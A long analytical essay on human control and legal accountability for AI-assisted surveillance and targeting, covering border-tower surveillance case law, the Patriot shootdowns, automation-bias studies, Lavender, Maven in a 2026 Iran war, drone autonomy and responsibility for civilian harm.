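- **Legal basis.** Russian law gave the police some authority, but the court had "strong doubts" about its quality. It allowed biometric processing in connection with any court proceedings and set no limits on who might become a target.
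- **Legitimate aim.** The court assumed that the police were trying to prevent crime.
- **Necessity and balance.** Live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. The man had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody, so there was no "pressing social need".

The judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* unanimously found a violation of Glukhin's right to private life. They declined to decide whether facial recognition is acceptable in general, and Cocito (2024) stresses that the ruling does not make the technology inherently incompatible with fundamental rights. Police would have a much stronger case for using it to find a murderer.

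### Watching everyone in a border region

The argument against permanently watching a whole border region starts from the premise that recording people's movements interferes with their private lives. The European Court accepts this for stored data, even when people are in public, but has found no interference when a camera shows a public place without recording. People's routines can suggest who they are even if a system does not identify their faces. A shape that leaves the same ranch house every morning is probably the rancher, so a border agency's defence that its towers detect only shapes would be weaker than it seems.

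In 2021 a US federal appeals court ruled on a similar problem in Baltimore, where police used aircraft to photograph most of the city in daylight. People appeared only as dots, but officers could follow a dot to a home. The court held that using this data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The ruling doesn't bind courts in the states along the Mexican border. The European Convention doesn't bind the United States, but it does apply to Greece, which runs cameras and radars along the Evros.

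The next premise is that surveillance must be necessary and cover no more people than its purpose requires. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court rejected the blanket retention of DNA and fingerprints from people who had not been convicted. According to European data-protection guidance quoted in *Glukhin*, covering everyone without distinction makes an interference more serious, and authorities must consider alternatives such as extra staff. The guidance concerns facial recognition, so it applies less strictly to a tower that cannot recognise anyone. Still, nearly everyone a border tower records has given no reason for suspicion.

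Border agencies can reasonably reply that they can't limit detection to suspects, because they don't know in advance who will cross. The European Court of Human Rights accepted similar reasoning in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021). It allowed the bulk interception of communications in principle, provided that strong safeguards applied at every stage, but found that Britain's safeguards fell short.

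This answer justifies scanning everyone much better than it justifies keeping everyone's data. Once an agent sees that a shape is a hiker, the agency has little reason to store the hiker's route for months. It could keep any footage it needs for investigating deaths, but block ordinary searches of it. An agency that wants a long, searchable history of a whole community should have to show what keeping it achieves. If the towers push people onto deadlier routes, that harm should also count in judging proportionality.

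Proportionality also depends on how long surveillance lasts and what area it covers. A camera trained on a smuggling route for a month after a rise in crossings is far easier to justify than one that overlooks most of San Clemente with no end date.

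## Human control over targeting

Someone has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage before an attack, and governments that use AI for targeting usually promise that a person will do this. DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". However, a person who approves every strike may still have little control over who is killed.

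### Judgment and control

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. This standard is stricter in one respect than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", because control has to last until the weapon hits something, while a commander can exercise judgment just once. Suppose a naval officer finds only enemy warships in an area of sea and launches a munition to hunt them. An hour later the officer's judgment may still be sound, but if the munition has no radio link, the officer can't control it. An operator who can abort a strike but sees only a red triangle on the screen has control but too little information to judge the target.

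The US government argues that a weapon should carry out its commander's intentions, and that more manual control doesn't always help. A missile that guides itself may well hit the intended tank more reliably than one that a frightened soldier steers. Critics answer that a government can call any level of human judgment "appropriate". The complaint is fair, but the alternative standard of "meaningful human control" isn't much more precise.

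American air defence has already had a standard like these. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the rules had long demanded "positive human control" but nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

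### Five conditions an inspector could check

An inspector could test either standard by asking about five things.

| Condition | What to check | How an officer who approves every strike can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Can the officer say how often it errs, and in what circumstances? | Knows only that headquarters trusts it |
| Information about the target | What evidence does the officer see, and how old is it? | Sees a name and a location, but no evidence |
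| Time | How long does the officer have for each target? | Has 40 more targets to clear within the hour |
| Power to stop | Can the officer refuse freely, and can an order to abort reach the weapon? | Must justify each refusal but no approvals |
| Limits | Who fixed the area, duration and type of target before launch? | Approves a strike wherever and whenever the weapon finds a match |

An officer could fail in every row of the table and still be "in the loop", since that phrase only means that a person selected or approved each target. A warship's crew can pass without being in the loop if it switches on a gun against incoming missiles for ten minutes, far from any airliner. The crew approves no individual shot, but it knows what the gun does, can switch it off, and has confined it to a place where it is very unlikely to hit anything else.

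Tight limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon can attack can partly make up for a lost link or a short decision time. Directive 3000.09 already requires such a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator. But limits can't make up for not knowing how the system behaves, because setting sensible limits requires that knowledge.

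### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's orders allowed them to fire in self-defence. The battery was also poorly informed because its communications equipment was still in transit, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

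As a safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. As Hawley recounts, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, switched on its seeker and found the F-18.

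A person therefore gave the order that led to the launch, but did not intend to launch anything. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. More time might have helped, but the main problem was that the officer did not know how the system would respond.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly aircraft flights. False alarms increase when harmless traffic far outnumbers threats, as it does at a border. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

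The board also blamed the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and poor links between air-defence units. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the shootdowns to how the military buys and develops software. These explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Better training helps a crew doubt a false track, while better software would show fewer false tracks and make it obvious that "ready" means "fire".

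The automation also did the job it was built for. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more missiles came, but Hawley says the restriction "took Patriot out of the fight", because asking permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows.

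Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A general described the crews' job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training can completely solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

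### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can erode a user's ability to "meaningfully control" an AI system, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Experiments can measure this bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

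People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking an algorithm's output than no course would. However, the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

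In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier experiment who had also been to university. The table covers the easier trials, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
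|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, which is encouraging for armies that train their officers well. Part of the gap may reflect skill at the task. In practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. However, the gap remains in the second row, where the estimates adjust for practice scores.

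Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as "algorithm aversion", an unwarranted distrust of good advice, and find it far more common than automation bias. Their figure for algorithm aversion is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those trials would count as rejecting the advice. The analysis used 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected if each cadet did five easy trials and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

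Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the label was no guide to its accuracy, although the paper treats the difference as a sign of good calibration. Trained officers may trust a system because they are told it passed its tests, which makes those tests very important.

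The cadets also faced no danger, no exhaustion and no superior demanding more targets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice and could not test whether they overlook a problem because the software raises no alert.

Studies outside the military also suggest that expertise helps. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Among the nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work than when paid online participants judged matters in which they had no stake. But an earlier review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors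 of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. Good training may therefore reduce these errors while more accurate software increases them.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described two main systems. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

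According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The data used to build it reportedly included some civil defence workers. Anyone above a chosen score became a potential target, and at one point the list reportedly held up to 37,000 people. Lowering the cut-off adds names and probably increases the share of mistakes, so setting it is one of the most important decisions in the process. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to a family, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

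The officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. One said that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The army had checked a random sample and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time.

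The investigation also described preset limits that let officers accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The New York Times supported part of this account in December 2024, reporting that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes very little work. The total is about 206 hours, which ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in under three days. If each check took 30 minutes, the total would be 18,500 hours, and 50 officers would need about six and a half weeks. That is slow for an army that wants thousands of targets immediately, but a large intelligence service could easily manage it.

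Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. If the 10 percent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would have caught hardly any of these mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men. The 37,000 figure counts everyone marked, whether or not they were attacked, and nobody outside the army knows how many strikes began with Lavender.

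The Israeli army rejected much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, the army holds that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources.

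Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later reporting in the Washington Post and emphasize the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. But the officers had said they chose to spend little time because their superiors had already approved the lists, not because the software set a 20-second deadline. On either account, the commanders' policy affected how much checking took place more than the software did.

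If the officers told the truth, a person approved each strike after very little time and without adequate information. According to the army, analysts examined independent evidence for every name. Logs of what each analyst opened, and for how long, could show which account is closer to the truth, but the army has not published any.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States has since used AI-assisted targeting on a larger scale than in its earlier wars. In 2026 American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources and ranked targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and states that Maven supported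 almost all of them. Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds. Each decision could have taken longer than that, because many teams can work at once and planners prepare targets long before a war. But a team that develops targets much faster must either check them much faster or hire more people to check, and Maven's main attraction is that it needs fewer people. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an American corps used Maven in an earlier exercise to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

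On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. More than 150 people died, 123 of them children, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI.

The site had been a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's summary of Bloomberg's report (2026). An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or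 for spotting flaws in it.

These staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was good, but the software's maker did not think checking the data was its job. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of mistake. A short list of what Maven does not check might have helped more than a general warning about automation bias.

CNN's reporting suggests another cause. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". That would be nearly the opposite of automation bias, since people overrode correct warnings from a computer. Both accounts may be true, because they concern different software and possibly different people.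 In either case, the officers had the power to stop the strike but lacked current information about the target. Human Rights Watch argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Trump administration has not published the investigation's findings.

AI had a more direct role in an earlier case, in Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but Shabibi notes that the US military rejected this. Detecting a vehicle is much easier than establishing who is in it, and a commander in the middle of a raid may have little time to consider the difference.

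### Speed, numbers and human error

The military case for faster targeting is strongest in defence. Hawley criticises the Patriot but says that a mass ballistic missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation, because operators who had to approve each shot could not keep up. Speed can also protect a military's own crews. A US general said AI had cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

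That argument does not apply to every target. A missile will land within minutes whether or not anyone has checked the track, but a building that has stood in the same place for 20 years will still be there tomorrow. Commanders may want to hit thousands of such buildings on the first day to gain surprise. Surprise is a real military advantage, but the deadline comes from their own plan rather than from the enemy.

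It is also unclear how much fast targeting contributes to winning. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes the former US official Steven Feldstein as saying that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Admiral Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. Feldstein and Cooper may both be right, since an army can destroy every target on its list without ending the war.

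Supporters add that people make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding cites the same disaster as evidence of badly developed military software. A frightened crew can miss correct information if a display presents it poorly, so the case supports better displays at least as much as more autonomy.

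Machines don't panic or seek revenge, and they can apply the same test to the thousandth target as to the first, but they repeat mistakes just as consistently. Two analysts working separately may disagree about a doubtful building and so discover the problem, whereas two copies of one program will give the same answer. Software is therefore most useful as a second opinion, especially if it can flag reasons against a strike. The warnings in the Pentagon's database could have served this purpose if officers had acted on them.

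Defenders of current practice say that such checks already exist. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the decision. These steps protect well only if each person looks at fresh evidence. If the lawyer and the commander both rely on the analyst's file, and the analyst relied on an old database entry, all three can approve the strike without anyone checking whether the building is now a school.

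Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, and that China and Russia have no qualms about letting AI control it. A rival's autonomous weapons may force a country to automate its air defences, but they are a weaker reason to spend less time checking a list of buildings to strike.

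### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Keeping a person in control of a drone until impact is hardest to defend when the drone is jammed. When a Russian jammer cuts the link to a Ukrainian drone, the drone usually misses unless it can guide itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of nearly seven drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. For a country with too few soldiers, that difference can decide whether it holds a position.

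How serious the ethical problem is depends on what the drone does after it loses the signal. Suppose the pilot has picked out a truck 400 metres from the drone, which flies at 100 kilometres an hour and will arrive in about 14 seconds. The pilot has seen the target, knows roughly how the drone will behave and has chosen one vehicle in one place. The pilot lacks only the ability to call off the strike during those 14 seconds. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either, and a shell may fly for a minute.

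A strike can remain under human control even if the drone loses its link to the operator. A ban on all autonomy after jamming would forbid strikes that a person has properly chosen, and would give an advantage to the side with the better jammers. It could also lead armies to use more artillery, which may be less accurate.

A drone's tracking software can lose the target that a person selected. Smoke may hide a truck, or an ambulance may pull up beside it and match the stored image better. The drone could then crash on empty ground, continue to the truck's last position or look for another vehicle. Crashing wastes a drone, and continuing is dangerous if the truck has left and someone else has arrived. Looking for another vehicle raises a different problem, because the software then chooses a target that no person has seen. The most defensible rule would allow the drone to finish an attack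 on the selected object but not to replace it with another, at least near civilians.

Soldiers may have good reasons to dislike this rule. A drone that has flown 15 kilometres over enemy positions may find a second military truck 50 metres from the first, with no civilians left nearby. A commander could reasonably approve a search in advance if it were limited to a small area and a minute or two. The same permission over an inhabited town would leave the choice between a military truck and a delivery van to the drone.

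Armies also have ways to keep the link between pilot and drone when the enemy jams radio signals. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it doesn't replace autonomy everywhere. Where it works, the pilot can watch the target until impact, and jamming is no longer a reason to let the drone decide.

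### One operator with many drones

Autonomy also lets one person supervise many drones, which saves even more soldiers. It changes what that person can decide, because attention soon runs out. Suppose a group of drones asks its operator to approve a target once a minute on average, and each request takes 30 seconds to judge. The operator is busy half the time. In the simplest model of a queue, in which requests arrive at random and vary in length,

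average wait = time per request × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. With *u* at 0.5, a request waits 30 seconds. If the drones find more targets and send 1.8 requests a minute, *u* rises to 0.9 and the average wait to four and a half minutes. The number of requests has not even doubled, but the wait is nine times as long. By then a truck may have driven away or a family may have walked up to it.

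An operator under this pressure will probably judge faster, approve targets in batches or stop looking carefully. The consequences depend heavily on the system's default. If a drone needs approval before it attacks, an overloaded operator misses opportunities, which reduces military effectiveness. If it attacks unless somebody stops it, as the Patriot does in automatic mode, an overloaded operator lets through strikes that nobody has examined, which endangers people near the target.

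One person with 50 drones can still make important decisions. The operator can choose the area, the hours, the kind of target and how many drones may attack, and can recall any drones that still have a link. The operator can also set the software to refer only doubtful cases, such as a vehicle with people around it. This works only if the software correctly identifies which cases are doubtful. If it classifies a target wrongly but with high confidence, it won't refer the case to the operator.

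A person operating a swarm cannot examine each target as the pilot of a single drone can. An army that promises a human decision on every strike must therefore keep the number of strike requests low enough for one person to judge, or add operators as the number of drones grows. If it wants one person to operate a larger swarm, it should say openly that the operator controls the area and class of target rather than each strike, and use this arrangement only where a commander can foresee what the drones will find.

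## Who answers when a system causes harm

When an AI-assisted system harms the wrong person, a court can convict an individual, a state can owe reparation, a company or agency can owe damages, and a minister can lose office. Each outcome requires different proof, so an incident can end a minister's career even if nobody is prosecuted.

### Who must prove what

| Who answers | Who must prove what | Usual result |
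|---|---|---|
| A person, for a crime | A prosecutor must prove the act and a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt | Prison |
| A state | The claimant must show that the state's forces or officials broke an international duty, but need not identify a guilty individual | Reparation or an apology |
| A manufacturer or agency | The injured person must normally prove a defect or unlawful conduct, damage, and a causal link between them | Damages |
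| A minister | Nobody has to prove anything, because it is enough that a prime minister or parliament loses confidence | Resignation |

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Families who are harmed can rarely use this rule themselves, because states are generally immune from claims in each other's courts. Human rights law helps them more. When only officials know how someone died, for example in custody, the European Court of Human Rights expects the state to explain the death convincingly.

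Suing the manufacturer is no easier in the United States. Relatives of people on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 sued both the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. An appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

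*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives American contractors another defence. It protects a company if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. A company that hid a high error rate would lose this protection.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. Andreas Matthias (2004) made the argument about such machines in general in *The responsibility gap*:

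1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and could control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it follows, so its maker can't predict its behaviour and its operator can't fully control it.
3. When the machine causes harm because of what it has learnt, nobody may meet the conditions for responsibility.
4. It would then be unjust to blame the maker or the operator.

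Robert Sparrow (2007) turned this into a case against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned that the weapon might choose wrongly and it then acted on its own experience.
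3. The commander can't, because the commander's orders don't determine which targets the weapon picks.
4. The machine can't, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. No other candidates remain, so armies should not use such weapons.

For most present-day systems, the claims about prediction are the weakest part of the argument. Engineers usually fix a target-recognition model before soldiers use it, so it doesn't learn from one strike to the next. Nobody can predict each mistake, but testers can estimate how often mistakes happen. Suppose a classifier on a surveillance tower labels one unarmed group in 50 as armed, and 1,000 unarmed groups pass the tower each month. A commander who connects the classifier to a weapon should expect about 20 false labels a month, and can be responsible for the resulting harm without knowing in advance which groups will be mislabeled.

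Sparrow accepted that commanders answer for ordinary weapons that go astray, but thought it less fair to blame them the more a weapon makes its own choices. He is right about any particular choice the weapon makes, but the commander can still be at fault for deciding to use it. Using one near civilians when nobody could estimate its error rate would be reckless. Some deaths will occur even when everyone takes proper care. Armies already cause such deaths with ordinary weapons, and the victims' families have a claim to compensation even if nobody deserves punishment.

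States are responsible for what their forces do even when no individual is at fault, but they owe reparation only if they broke a rule. The rules on attacks depend on what the attacker reasonably expected and what precautions were feasible. If an army took reasonable care and its software failed in a way nobody foresaw, the state may not have broken any rule. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes that states should have to pay for unlawful harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual is to blame, but no treaty requires this yet.

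Armies could also assign responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggested that a senior officer could agree before deployment to answer for whatever the weapon does. That officer would have a strong reason to ask for the test results. The agreement could justify dismissing the officer afterwards, but it would not prove the guilty state of mind that a criminal court requires. An army might also assign responsibility to the operator, who has the least influence over the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in that position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

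### Why command responsibility fits badly

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit, but this doctrine covers less than its name suggests. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
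- the commander knew about the crime or should have known;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or have the offenders punished.

A drone cannot commit a crime, because criminal law applies to people. An operator who honestly mistakes farmers for fighters normally lacks the necessary intent, and so has not committed a crime either. The commander is then not responsible for a subordinate's crime, because there was none, however careless the choice of system was. The "should have known" standard does not change this, because it covers subordinates' crimes, not software errors.

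A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with personally committing a crime. In *Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as a wilful one. On that reading, a commander might be guilty if they sent a weapon into a town knowing that it could not tell civilians from soldiers. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness would probably not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court.

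Military discipline has a lower threshold than criminal prosecution. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime. It accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but reserved the term "war crime" for intentional acts.

### One strike, from the tower to the drone

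Suppose during a war a border tower films six farm workers carrying irrigation pipes at dusk, and its software labels them an armed group. A decision-support system ranks them third among 40 possible targets because of that label and because they are near a path enemy soldiers use. An operator looks at the entry for 25 seconds and approves a strike. A pilot flies a drone to the coordinates and kills all six.

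| Person | What they knew | What they did not know | Records an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the tower's maker | The software often mistook tools for rifles at dusk | That the army used the labels for targeting | Test results, software version, warnings to the army |
| Commander who put the system into use | Its average accuracy, and that operators could approve a target from one camera | Possibly, how much worse it was at dusk | Approval papers, settings, and who changed them |
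| Operator | The label, the rank and a ten-second clip | That the rank partly repeated the label | A recording of the screen, with times, and earlier decisions |
| Drone pilot | That an operator had approved the target | That nobody had confirmed the weapons | Drone video, radio messages, times of launch and impact |

The operator probably thought that the label and the rank were two separate pieces of evidence, although both depended on the same mistake. A murder charge against the operator would fail unless the operator saw that the men were carrying pipes. The pilot is in a similar position, but if the drone's video clearly showed pipes, the pilot had a duty to call off the attack.

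The commander's responsibility may depend on whether the engineer's warning reached them. A commander who read it and still let operators approve targets from one camera at dusk was arguably reckless. If the company withheld the warning, it would lose the *Boyle* defence, although an American court could still reject the families' claim because the deaths occurred in combat. If a second camera was available and nobody used it, the state may have broken its duty to verify the target, regardless of what each person knew.

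An investigator would need the tower's original footage, because a log containing only "armed group, six people" would reproduce the error. The investigator would also need records of the operator's earlier decisions, to see whether 25 seconds was the normal time for a check. If it was, the fault lies largely with whoever set the workload, and punishing one operator would leave the next in the same position.

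### The Kabul strike and its inquiry

A human decision at every step does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a strike. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. The strike team believed that the driver was preparing another bombing, and the crew fired a missile at the car in a family courtyard. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

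General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The New York Times then published evidence that Ahmadi had been carrying water containers, and a week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people for his review of the strike. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the missile launch, though he said the child was easy to miss. He recommended having someone on hand to challenge a strike team's assumptions.

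Said's investigation found no violation of the law, and in December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. No minister resigned, and the United States offered the family payments as condolence rather than as compensation for an unlawful act.

The investigators had hours of video and could question the people involved, so a lack of records does not explain the result. They judged the team by what it believed at the time, and the team sincerely believed it was stopping a bomber. That belief is a good defence to a murder charge, but it does less to show that the United States did everything feasible to verify the target. The Air Force's own inspector general was also not the most independent person to decide that question.

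### American civilian-harm programmes since 2025

The Kabul strike helped prompt a broader reform, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Pentagon launched in 2022. It called for real-time maps of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, although the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre survived with a handful of staff. Current and former national security staff also told Allam that the administration had fired inspectors general and let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force.

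Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). They found that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. Members of Congress have accused Hegseth of having "defunded, impeded" the work, possibly in breach of the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

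The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025. That figure excludes everyone who died in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm. This is plausible, but civilian deaths also rise when a country fights more, and nobody can say how many of these deaths the programme would have prevented.

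The effect on investigations is easier to see. After a strike, somebody has to save the footage, take reports from relatives and work out which aircraft hit which house. Now that so few staff are left and the records database Turse described is gone, the Pentagon may be unable to confirm an account from a victim's family even if it is true.

### Frontex and the burden of proof

European judges have recently made it easier to obtain records from Frontex, the EU's border agency. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people in April 2020 to seek asylum. He says police took their phones and the authorities forced them back out to sea in a raft without an engine, while a surveillance plane working for Frontex flew overhead. He sued the agency for €500,000.

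Anyone who sues an EU agency for damages must normally prove that it seriously breached a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused actual damage. The EU's General Court dismissed Hamoudi's case because he had not proved conclusively that he was present at the incident he was suing over. His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative group Bellingcat, and four screenshots from its videos.

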